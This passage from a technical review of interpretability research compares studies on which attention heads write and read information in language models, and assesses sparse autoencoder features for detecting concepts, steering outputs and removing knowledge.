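For a fair test, researchers would therefore patch k writing heads at all the storing tokens and k reading heads at the answering token. They would choose both groups by the same method, test them on new prompts, compare them with random heads from the same layers, and try both insertion and removal.

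The comparison should also repeat the patches with different donor prompts. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested 42 components of a language model four times, each time pairing the prompts with different donors. The tests found statistically significant effects for 21, 19, 15 and 23 components, but only 14 components had significant effects in all four. Another 12 had significant effects in some tests but not others, and 10 of those were individual heads in a single layer. A count of important heads from one set of donors can therefore be substantially too high.

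### Sixteen heads on each side

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, come closer to this test. They study Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model is given an image of four panels in a strip, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The question is "What is the letter inside the star?", and the model answers after the colon in "Answer:".

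At the word "star", heads that Gandikota and colleagues call binding heads match the word to a panel in the image and write a pointer, a code for that panel's location. At the colon, relay heads read the pointer from the earlier text, and gaze heads then use it to fetch the letter from the image.

To measure the effect of each group, they copied activations from a run with a different image and a different shape in the question. Suppose the answer in that run was in panel 3. If the copied activations carry the pointer, the model should give the letter in panel 3 of its own image. This happened in 85.9 per cent of new cases when they copied the outputs of 16 binding heads, and in 87.5 per cent when they copied the values that 16 relay heads read. It almost never happened with random heads.

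The percentages are similar partly because the researchers doubled the number of heads in each group until the patch worked in at least 80 per cent of validation cases. The group sizes are more informative. Both groups first met this standard at 16 of the model's 1,152 heads, so writing and reading were about equally concentrated, to within a factor of two.

The binding heads also act through the relay heads. When only the relay heads in an otherwise unedited run read from a run with patched binding heads, the pointer moved in 89.0 per cent of cases. When the binding heads stayed patched but the relay heads read the original values, the original answer returned in 99.8 per cent of cases.

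Removal gave a very different result. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the 16 binding heads and two related heads from attending to the image at the word "star", the model still gave the right answer in 84.9 per cent of cases. When they blocked the 16 relay heads from attending to the text at the colon, it did so in only 7.8 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent when they blocked random heads.

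This is the best evidence that reading is more concentrated, but the two removals differ in scope. The first blocks heads at one token, and other tokens can also match the question with the image. Even blocking every head at "star" from attending to the image left 40.4 per cent of answers intact. The second cuts off all the earlier text. It also seems to disrupt more than the pointer, since 7.8 per cent is well below the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the four panels at random. Blocking the binding heads at every text token would be a fairer comparison with the second removal.

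The pointer also reaches the colon by more than one route. Stopping the colon from attending to "star" left 99.7 per cent of answers correct, because the tokens in between already carried the pointer. Blocking both routes reduced the figure to 25.3 per cent, about chance.

Reading can also be redundant. Copying the queries of 32 gaze heads moved the answer to the other panel in 74.0 per cent of cases, so these heads can control which letter the model reads. But when the researchers blocked the same heads from the image, 88.2 per cent of answers remained correct, because the tokens between "star" and the colon had also read the letter. When the researchers blocked those tokens from the image as well, only 2.6 per cent of answers remained correct.

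Li's phrase better fits a version of the task with several matching panels, where the model has to choose the next panel after each letter. Gandikota and colleagues found no small set of heads that makes this choice, which forms over layers 20 to 25. Yet copying the queries of the gaze heads, which read the result, changed the next answer in 88.2 per cent of cases.

Their results also cast doubt on using the whole stream as an upper limit on the effect of copying heads. Copying the entire stream at "star" moved the pointer in at most 36.1 per cent of cases at any one layer, far less often than copying 16 heads. The binding heads write the pointer over layers 15 to 21, but some relay heads already read it at layer 19. A patch at one layer therefore comes too late for some relay heads and too early to replace what the last binding heads add. The benchmark of 0.57 for Li's writing heads may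 be too low for the same reason. Patching all heads at the storing tokens in every layer would give a better benchmark.

### Matched groups over a span of tokens

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) covered many information-storing tokens at once. Qwen3-14B first reasoned in text, then assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries from a list of 5,651 codes in the prompt. The first letter of a code stands for a broad clinical area, and the experiment tested which heads determine that letter.

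Saha Roy cut the reasoning short at different points and made the model name a code immediately. In 36 per cent of cases, this first produced the right letter during the reasoning just before the code, typically seven tokens before the model wrote it. Saha Roy then removed either the 16 heads that mattered most over the 64 tokens up to the point where the right letter first appeared in a forced answer, or the 16 that mattered most when the model wrote the code. The figures show the share of the model's preference for the right letter in the forced answer that was lost when the heads were removed. A share above 1 means the preference reversed.

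| Heads removed | Over the 64 reasoning tokens | At the forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads active during the reasoning | 1.32 | 0.48 |
| 16 heads active at the answer | 0.16 | 1.01 |

When all 64 tokens were included, the earlier group had at least as large an effect as the later one. The extra tokens alone don't explain this, because removing the later group from the same 64 tokens had little effect.

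The early heads mattered much less for the code that the model actually wrote than for the forced answer. When Saha Roy removed them but kept the rest of the original reasoning, the preference for the letter fell by only 23 per cent as much. By then the text contained clues to the code, which the later heads could read. A reasoning model can thus store a conclusion in the text it writes as well as in its activations, which makes the early heads partly redundant.

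### When the whole stream works and its parts do not

Mazaheri's main experiment tests a conclusion much like Li's. The prompt contains a table that assigns symbols to four languages, followed by a passage in one of those languages. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, has to give the symbol for the passage's language, which the prompt never identifies.

Mazaheri copied activations at the last 12 tokens from a donor prompt, which had a passage in another language and a different table. If the patch transfers the language, the model should look up the new language in the original prompt's table and give a symbol that the donor prompt doesn't contain, so it can't succeed by copying the donor's answer. The score is the rate at which the model gives this symbol minus the average rate for the other wrong symbols.

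Patching the whole stream at layer 42 scored 0.425, but patching all 14 attention and MLP outputs in layers 36 to 42 together scored only 0.025, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Those outputs may still be important. The stream at layer 42 is essentially the stream that enters layer 36 plus those 14 outputs, and patching the stream at layer 33 or earlier had no detectable effect either. Two parts that do almost nothing when patched alone therefore have a large effect together, as with an AND gate or a threshold. Mazaheri suggests that one reason early patches fail is that later layers can still attend to the original passage and work out its language again. Patching only the outputs may fail because they don't fit the unpatched stream around them.

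The study also compared what each component makes readable with its effect on the answer. It measured readability with the Jacobian lens, which uses an average linear approximation of the later layers to estimate which words an activation favours. All three patches were at layer 39, on the same 80 prompt pairs.

| Patched at layer 39 | Shift in how readable the new language is | Shift towards the new answer | Answers that switched |
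|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream | 1.83 | 2.56 | 29 |
| Attention block | 1.68 | 0.44 | 1 |
| One attention head | 1.63 | 0.35 | 0 |

One head made the new language almost as readable through the lens as the whole stream did, but had only 14 per cent of the stream's effect on the answer. Lens results alone would therefore misleadingly suggest that a single head does nearly all the reading. On a second, object-tracking task, no single head dominated even in the lens results.

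The computation that produces the answer can also span several tokens. In a separate comparison, patching the residual stream at all 12 positions scored 0.34, while patching only the last token scored 0.03, although it shifted the logits towards the new answer. The last position is a strict bottleneck only at the end of the network, because in earlier layers the model can still move information there from nearby tokens.

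Part of the stream's effect lay along one direction. When Mazaheri removed the lens direction for the donor's language from the patched activation, the rate of predicted answers fell by 19 to 46 per cent, so at least half of the effect remained. Removing an equally large component along a random direction made almost no difference.

### One head in a choice between numbers

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, avoided the problem of several tokens storing information by editing activations at only one. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it chose 17. When they raised the activation of one MLP neuron just before the answer, the model chose 15. Both answers start with the digit 1, and the intervention had ended by the time the model processed that digit. The intervention could therefore affect the second digit only through the cached keys and values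 of the edited position.

They measured the log-probability of 7 minus that of 5. The edit lowered this margin from 0.39 to −0.03. Restoring the original cached values at two layers, but not the original keys, reversed about 54 per cent of the change. To find the heads that read those values, they replaced the output of one head in layer 33 in the edited run with its output under the restored values.

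| | Head 26 | The other 31 heads in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated immediate effect on the margin | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Final effect on the margin | 0.153 | 0.034 |
| Final effect with later MLP outputs held fixed | 0.033 | 0.031 |

Head 26 was the main reader in its layer, accounting for 82 per cent of the layer's effect. It accounted for only 36 per cent of the change caused by the edit, so it was not the main reader in the model as a whole.

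The last row shows that head 26's lead over the other heads depended on later layers. The changes in the two sets of outputs were about equally large and had almost the same immediate effect on the margin. Most of the difference came from how the MLP blocks in the last two layers responded. When Huang and Liu held those blocks' outputs fixed, the gap fell from 0.119 to 0.0025.

Li ranked heads by their estimated direct contribution before patching them. Such a ranking can miss a head whose effect grows in later layers, so the smallest effective set of reading heads could be smaller than Li's.

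It is still a single case, which Huang and Liu picked because the answer changed. The two numbers were nearly tied on this prompt: the margin was 0.39, compared with a median of about 20 over 18 prompts. On another prompt, head 26 supplied 64 per cent of the layer's effect and 28 per cent of the total, and the answer stayed at 17. When the MLP outputs were held fixed on that prompt, the other heads had a slightly larger effect than head 26. The experiment also can't show whether writing or reading is more concentrated, because the researchers chose to edit a single neuron.

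### Heads that attend to an image and heads that reveal it

Researchers can also compare where a single attention head attends with what it writes. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, studied both in four vision-language models with 1,152 heads each. The models saw five or six pictures and had to choose the caption for the one containing, for example, a zebra.

A pointer head, in their terms, attends mainly to the right picture when the model reads the word "zebra". To find writer heads, they trained a small classifier on each head's output and tested whether it could identify the right picture among 1,200. The top 100 pointer heads and the top 100 writer heads had 35 to 47 in common, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The writer heads were spread more widely across layers, with 47 to 60 of them in layers 18 to 27, compared with 71 to 82 of the pointer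 heads.

This result suggests distributed writing but doesn't establish it, because the writer score measures what can be decoded from a head's output, not what the model uses. Park and colleagues therefore removed up to 30 heads at a time while the models answered yes-or-no questions about one picture among several. Removing heads from both lists reduced accuracy most consistently. Removing heads only on the writer list did little more damage than removing random heads.

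Heads that were only on the pointer list had mixed effects. In one model, removing 25 or more of them often did at least as much damage as removing heads that were on both lists. The comparison also slightly favours the shared heads, which probably include more of the strongest heads on each list because the two rankings agree more near the top. Comparing heads with similar scores would show whether the combination of pointing and writing matters in itself.

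Some writer-only heads seem to repeat information that is also elsewhere in the model. In the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, the classifier identified the right picture 33 per cent of the time from these heads' full outputs, and did equally well using only the part of the outputs that came from that picture. With that part removed, it still succeeded about 16 per cent of the time, so the outputs also contained information about the picture that came from other tokens.

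The patching evidence does not establish that reading generally involves fewer components than writing. With equal numbers of heads, writing heads and reading heads had similar effects in the panel task and in clinical coding. The verdict neurons of Ahmad and colleagues may be a counterexample, since one or two of them write enough about a statement's truth to recover more than a quarter of the decision. There is better evidence that models often store information in several places, so removing some of the components that write it has little effect. Reading is sometimes redundant in the same way, as the gaze heads show.

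### What the weights show

Weights offer a different kind of evidence, because anyone can compare a component's output direction with the input directions of later components without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this for autoencoder features in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out normalisation, their four comparisons are

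input tokens = e_i · (token embeddings)

output tokens = v_i · (output matrix)

query effect = v_i · W_Q

key effect = v_i · W_K

where e_i is the feature's encoder direction and v_i its decoder direction. The matrices W_Q and W_K belong to a head in the next layer. The first comparison estimates which words activate the feature, and the second which words it promotes. The other two estimate how it changes where the next layer attends.

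In Llama, a feature's encoder is most informative in the early layers and its decoder in the late ones. Early in the model, many encoders match a coherent group of input words, but almost no decoders match a coherent group of output words. By the last layer, more than half of the decoders do. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1 per cent of features have either kind of match. Li's autoencoder was at layer 14 of the same model, so projecting its features onto words might well reveal little about the conclusion they carry.

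The attention comparisons give some support to the idea that reading is concentrated. Liu and Deng simulated how strongly each feature would attend to every other one. Many features had a specialised role in at least one head of the next layer, but few did in any given head. They confirmed the predictions by removing features on text where those features fired strongly. Removing a feature predicted to control a head's query changed the head's attention more than removing a similar feature without that role, with a median ratio of at least 43. For features predicted to attract attention, the median ratio was at least 9.

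These tests cover a reading head's queries and keys but not the values through which it would carry a conclusion. They also stop at the next layer, whereas Li's strongest reading head on Llama was in layer 26. Removing a feature tests only its decoder, because the encoder has already computed the feature's activation.

MLP neurons show a similar difference between reading and writing. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compared each neuron's input and output weights with its behaviour in a model built like GPT-2 small. The input weights identified 59 per cent of the eight tokens that drive a neuron most strongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The output weights alone narrowed what a neuron promotes only to about a seventh of the vocabulary, because its influence depends just as much on when it fires. But these figures measure how easily a person can interpret each set of weights,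 not how many components take part.

Oskin also found that the number of components behind an answer depends greatly on how they are counted. Suppose two components each add 5 to a logit, a thousand others each add 0.1, and another thousand each subtract 0.1. The total is 10, and the two large components are enough to reach 90 per cent of it. If we ignore the signs, the total is 210, and reaching 90 per cent takes 1,792 components. In the real model, the median number of components needed was 53 with signs and 23,971 without.

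The smaller number isn't just an effect of the arithmetic, because for the typical prediction tested, Oskin could keep eight components at the last position, set all the others there to zero and still get the same word. But the components at earlier tokens continued to work normally, so the test measures concentration only at the last position. Tracing a prediction's dependencies back through the model led to between 1 and 3 per cent of its components, which is far more than eight, although by a different criterion. Using signed values to count the components that read and unsigned values to count those that write would produce a large difference even if there were none.

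### What weights alone cannot establish

The weights don't even determine a unique list of components. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, divide a weight matrix into parts that each read along one direction v_c and write along another, u_c:

output = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 when part c is in use and 0 otherwise. With every part in use, many different sets of parts give the same matrix. For example, a matrix that leaves two-dimensional vectors unchanged can have one part that copies the horizontal coordinate and another that copies the vertical one. Two parts that copy along the diagonals do exactly the same job.

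To choose between such descriptions, Cao and colleagues use the model's activations. They train an autoencoder and the weight parts together, so that each feature switches one part on or off. They estimate the connection between two parts by multiplying how well one's output direction matches the other's input direction by how strongly the two act together. On GPT-2 small, this recovered known steps in the task of choosing who receives an object. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge identified which of five text examples didn't belong with a part 62 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for parts from an earlier method, the same as guessing.

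However, the method can't test whether reading is more concentrated than writing, because it assigns exactly one weight part to each feature from the start. If the model used twenty parts to respond to one feature, the method would have to describe them differently.

Even with a fixed set of components, weights show only which connections are possible. Suppose a feature at token j changes by Δf_i, and a head at the last token gives j an attention weight of A. If the attention pattern stays the same and we ignore normalisation,

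effect on the answer ≈ A × Δf_i × (g · W_O W_V v_i)

where W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices, and g is the sensitivity of the answer to the stream at the last token. The matrices and v_i are fixed and can be read off directly. A, Δf_i and g depend on the prompt, so a strong match in the weights has no effect through this route if the head ignores the token or the feature's activation doesn't change. Huang and Liu's experiment shows why g has to be measured too, since later MLP blocks can turn two almost equal contributions into very different effects on the answer.

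## Results from practical use: detection, steering and removal

Researchers try to use internal features to monitor a model for a concept, steer its output towards one, and remove knowledge or abilities. If a feature can detect a concept without affecting the model's output, it may work well for monitoring but fail for steering and removal. Applied benchmarks test this on hundreds of concepts, but most of these are topics and text patterns rather than conclusions that a model has to derive.

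### Autoencoder features as detectors

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detectors on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they fitted a probe to the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with ordinary probes on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. They then simulated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one with the best validation score, with and without the autoencoder probes.

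When balanced data was plentiful, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option made average performance slightly worse. The option brought no average gain when examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. When the test text differed from the training text, for example because it was in another language, autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression.

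Other studies have reported better results for autoencoder features. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), argues that these results need not conflict with the less favorable ones, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, select features and choose a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves found an apparent advantage for autoencoder features when they pooled them over many tokens, but it shrank once the ordinary probe could also use many tokens.

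Li's best detector might not monitor other text well either, since its perfect AUC comes from 12 instances of one task. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), both linear probes and autoencoders can fail when familiar concepts appear in combinations that were not in the training data.

### The same direction as detector and control

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods on both detection and steering in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of autoencoder features at each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. For each concept, a language model generated 144 training examples. To steer, they added a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the Gemma model answered ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.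 The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both roles | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
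| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference of means detect equally well, but the difference of means steers 2.4 times as well. We would expect this from the theory of signal and detector directions. Vector length is unlikely to explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength separately for each method and concept.

The two autoencoder rows test the central question more directly. Choosing the feature that best detects the concept, instead of the one whose description matches it, raised the AUC by 0.22 but slightly lowered the steering score. A single direction can still do both jobs, as ReFT-r1's direction detects and steers fairly well. Unlike the probe, ReFT-r1 is also trained for its effect on the output.

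Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated autoencoders. They labelled features of Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but they still scored below prompting. Skipping the step that selected features for their effect on the output made only a modest difference, so features that matched a topic well often steered towards it too.

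That is evidence against a general gap between detecting and steering, at least for topics. But the comparison with LoRA is uneven. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen used topics for which they had found a well-matched feature. Prompting also scored higher on their topics.

Baseline scores have also risen. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. Adjusting many sparse features together gave the best score on five of six steering targets in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), but its lead over an optimised dense direction was small (0.950 against 0.907 on one target and 1.399 against 1.389 on another).

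### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain much of the poor steering by the choice of features. They apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction to find the 20 tokens it promotes most, and then compute two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also among those 20.
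- The output score is the rise in probability of the best-placed of the 20, weighted by its rank, when they amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,".

In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both, and few features anywhere scored high on both.

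One input feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". An output feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", although its input score is 0. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a messy-haired girl in a crowd.

When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of promoted tokens in each generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is partly circular because the selection and the outcome use the same 20 tokens. The AxBench judge provides a more independent test:

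| Autoencoder features on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The nearly threefold gain they report is relative to AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own run without selection, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Selection also drops concepts whose features fail the threshold, while the competing methods' scores cover all the concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may therefore find that it has been dropped.

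The output score may also miss features that carry a conclusion, because a feature in a middle layer can affect the answer through later attention heads without promoting any matching token.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

People often choose an autoencoder because its features are easy to describe. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether such autoencoders also steer better. They trained 90 of them on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They scored steering with AxBench's procedure on 100 features per autoencoder.

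They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which without ties is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The association was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active features. It was −0.22 for those with about 520, which is not distinguishable from zero.

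Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token.

| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report a 52.5 per cent improvement over the output score, but that figure is the difference between two percentage gains over the unselected features. Dividing the last row by the one above it gives improvements of 41, 37 and 13 per cent, or 30 per cent on average. Some of this improvement may come from the procedure, because they tried several subsets of features for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best.

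After selection by confidence, the coefficient fell to 0.08, with an interval that includes zero. Interpretability scores are therefore a poor guide to which autoencoder will steer best once someone has picked its most effective features. But the study compares averages for whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether more interpretable features steer better than less interpretable ones in the same autoencoder.

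### Why observation cannot settle the effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that no score based only on activations and outputs can generally determine what an intervention will do. Let F(x) be the output for activation x, and let x₁ be the activation on one of the observed prompts. Choose a vector z at right angles to every difference between the observed activations. Then

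F(x) and F(x) + z · (x − x₁)

agree on every observed prompt. But if a researcher adds an edit Δ to the activation, the second function changes by an extra z · Δ, which can be any size and have either sign. Unless Δ lies entirely within the observed variation, a correlation, a difference of means or a probe weight would be the same for both functions. Calculating the gradient or running the intervention resolves the question.

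Guo and colleagues compared predictions with the results of interventions on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When removing a single feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of that effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while a probe did so in only 17 to 35 per cent. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature that fired elsewhere, which is probably why it scored below half.

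In one example, Gemma-2-9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by statistical association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards, but their wider tests were consistent with it. Feature sets chosen by estimated effect had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights.

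They also report that steering vectors lay almost entirely outside the directions along which the observed activations varied. This is not very surprising, because each group contained at most eleven prompts, whose activations can differ along at most ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Ablation and steering as tests of a feature's role

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) argues that steering is a better test of a feature's role than ablation. The researchers studied features that distinguish the default assistant in Gemma-3-4B from characters it plays. They argue that ablating one feature often changes nothing because related features carry the same information and the model can recompute it at another token. Steering adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies, so redundancy can't hide the effect. In a preliminary check, for which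 they give no figures, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it.

The main objection is that strong steering can put the network in states that never occur in normal use. Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted twice a feature's peak activation at every token, although one of their most important features normally fires on only 1 to 3 per cent of tokens. They acknowledge this and so interpret only the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size.

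Their control experiment shows that even consistency is a weak criterion. They steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, at strengths typical of real features. A direction passed if, in at least two of six test conditions, the judge found the same kind of change in at least 10 of 12 outputs. At the early layer, 72 per cent of the random directions passed, compared with 60 per cent at the middle layer and 40 per cent at the late layer. None produced the assistant-like behaviour that some real features did, so the kind of change a direction causes is better evidence than whether it causes one.

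Steering tests sufficiency and ablation tests necessity, so neither can replace the other. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) applied both to 22 translation features from Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that had appeared in all four of its searches. Only one feature in each model consistently improved translation when amplified and worsened it when removed. Another feature lowered the translation score, which measures overlap with a reference text, by 8 to 15 points when removed and by 1 to 2 points when amplified. Steering alone would not have shown how much translation depends on that feature.

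Ablating a group of features, or clamping the group as Li did, addresses redundancy without extreme activations, although the combination may still be unusual.

### Suppressing French without removing it

A model may stop producing something that it can still use, which complicates claims of removal. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, an ICML 2026 study, tested this on Gemma 3. Ablating a single French-specific feature suppressed the model's production of French but left intact its comprehension of French and its results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The study concludes that such interventions change what a model tends to generate, not what it has learned.

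Unlike Li's best detector, this one feature has a large effect. Output language may be unusually easy to control because the same choice applies to every word of an answer. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) also switched the output language with one feature at one layer, in up to 90 per cent of cases. But *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found some redundancy among French features in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating several of them together harmed the model's predictions of French text more than their separate effects would suggest, while other languages showed no similar interaction.

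If a feature is used only to produce French, the model can still understand French after the feature is removed. This is a simpler explanation for surviving comprehension than redundancy. An experiment that measures only how much French the model writes can't distinguish this case from removing the concept of French entirely.

Attempts to remove hazardous knowledge had related problems. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that setting features to zero was ineffective, so they had to force them to negative values, which the autoencoder never produces itself. Changing several features at once also caused side effects. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reduces these side effects by first using features to detect the unwanted topic, then clamping them only when the input concerns it. This can be a useful safeguard,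 but the knowledge stays in the model's weights, and the model can still use it on any input the detector misses.

### What each purpose requires

A high AUC is not enough to make a detector of rare events useful in practice. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90 per cent of harmful requests while flagging 1 per cent of the others. Its AUC could be above 0.99, but in a million requests it would catch 90 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, therefore also measured the share of positive cases their probes caught at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With one to ten positive examples, training on many ordinary examples, rather than only as many as there were positive ones, raised this share by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonest answers,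 averaged over the five best probes.

A detector can work without having any causal effect, but an edit has to reproduce most of the concept's effect. Even Li's top 30 features, with a recovery of 0.54, would only just change the answer if the two runs were equally far from a tie. Whoever makes the edit also has to test it on new prompts, because a feature's effect can vary between prompts, and check that it doesn't damage unrelated answers.

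Before claiming that a model has lost some knowledge, researchers need to test every remaining route to it, including other features, other tokens, the autoencoder's reconstruction error and other languages. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that changing the features cannot alter the reconstruction error, and Tiwari and colleagues found that most of one probe's score came from it. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have developed and tested almost all unlearning methods in a single language.

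Testing only a model's output can't show whether the model has lost information or merely stopped expressing it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) therefore proposes trying to restore the missing features inside the model. If the information returns, the removal method had only suppressed it. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the information was deleted, because a different restoration method might still succeed.
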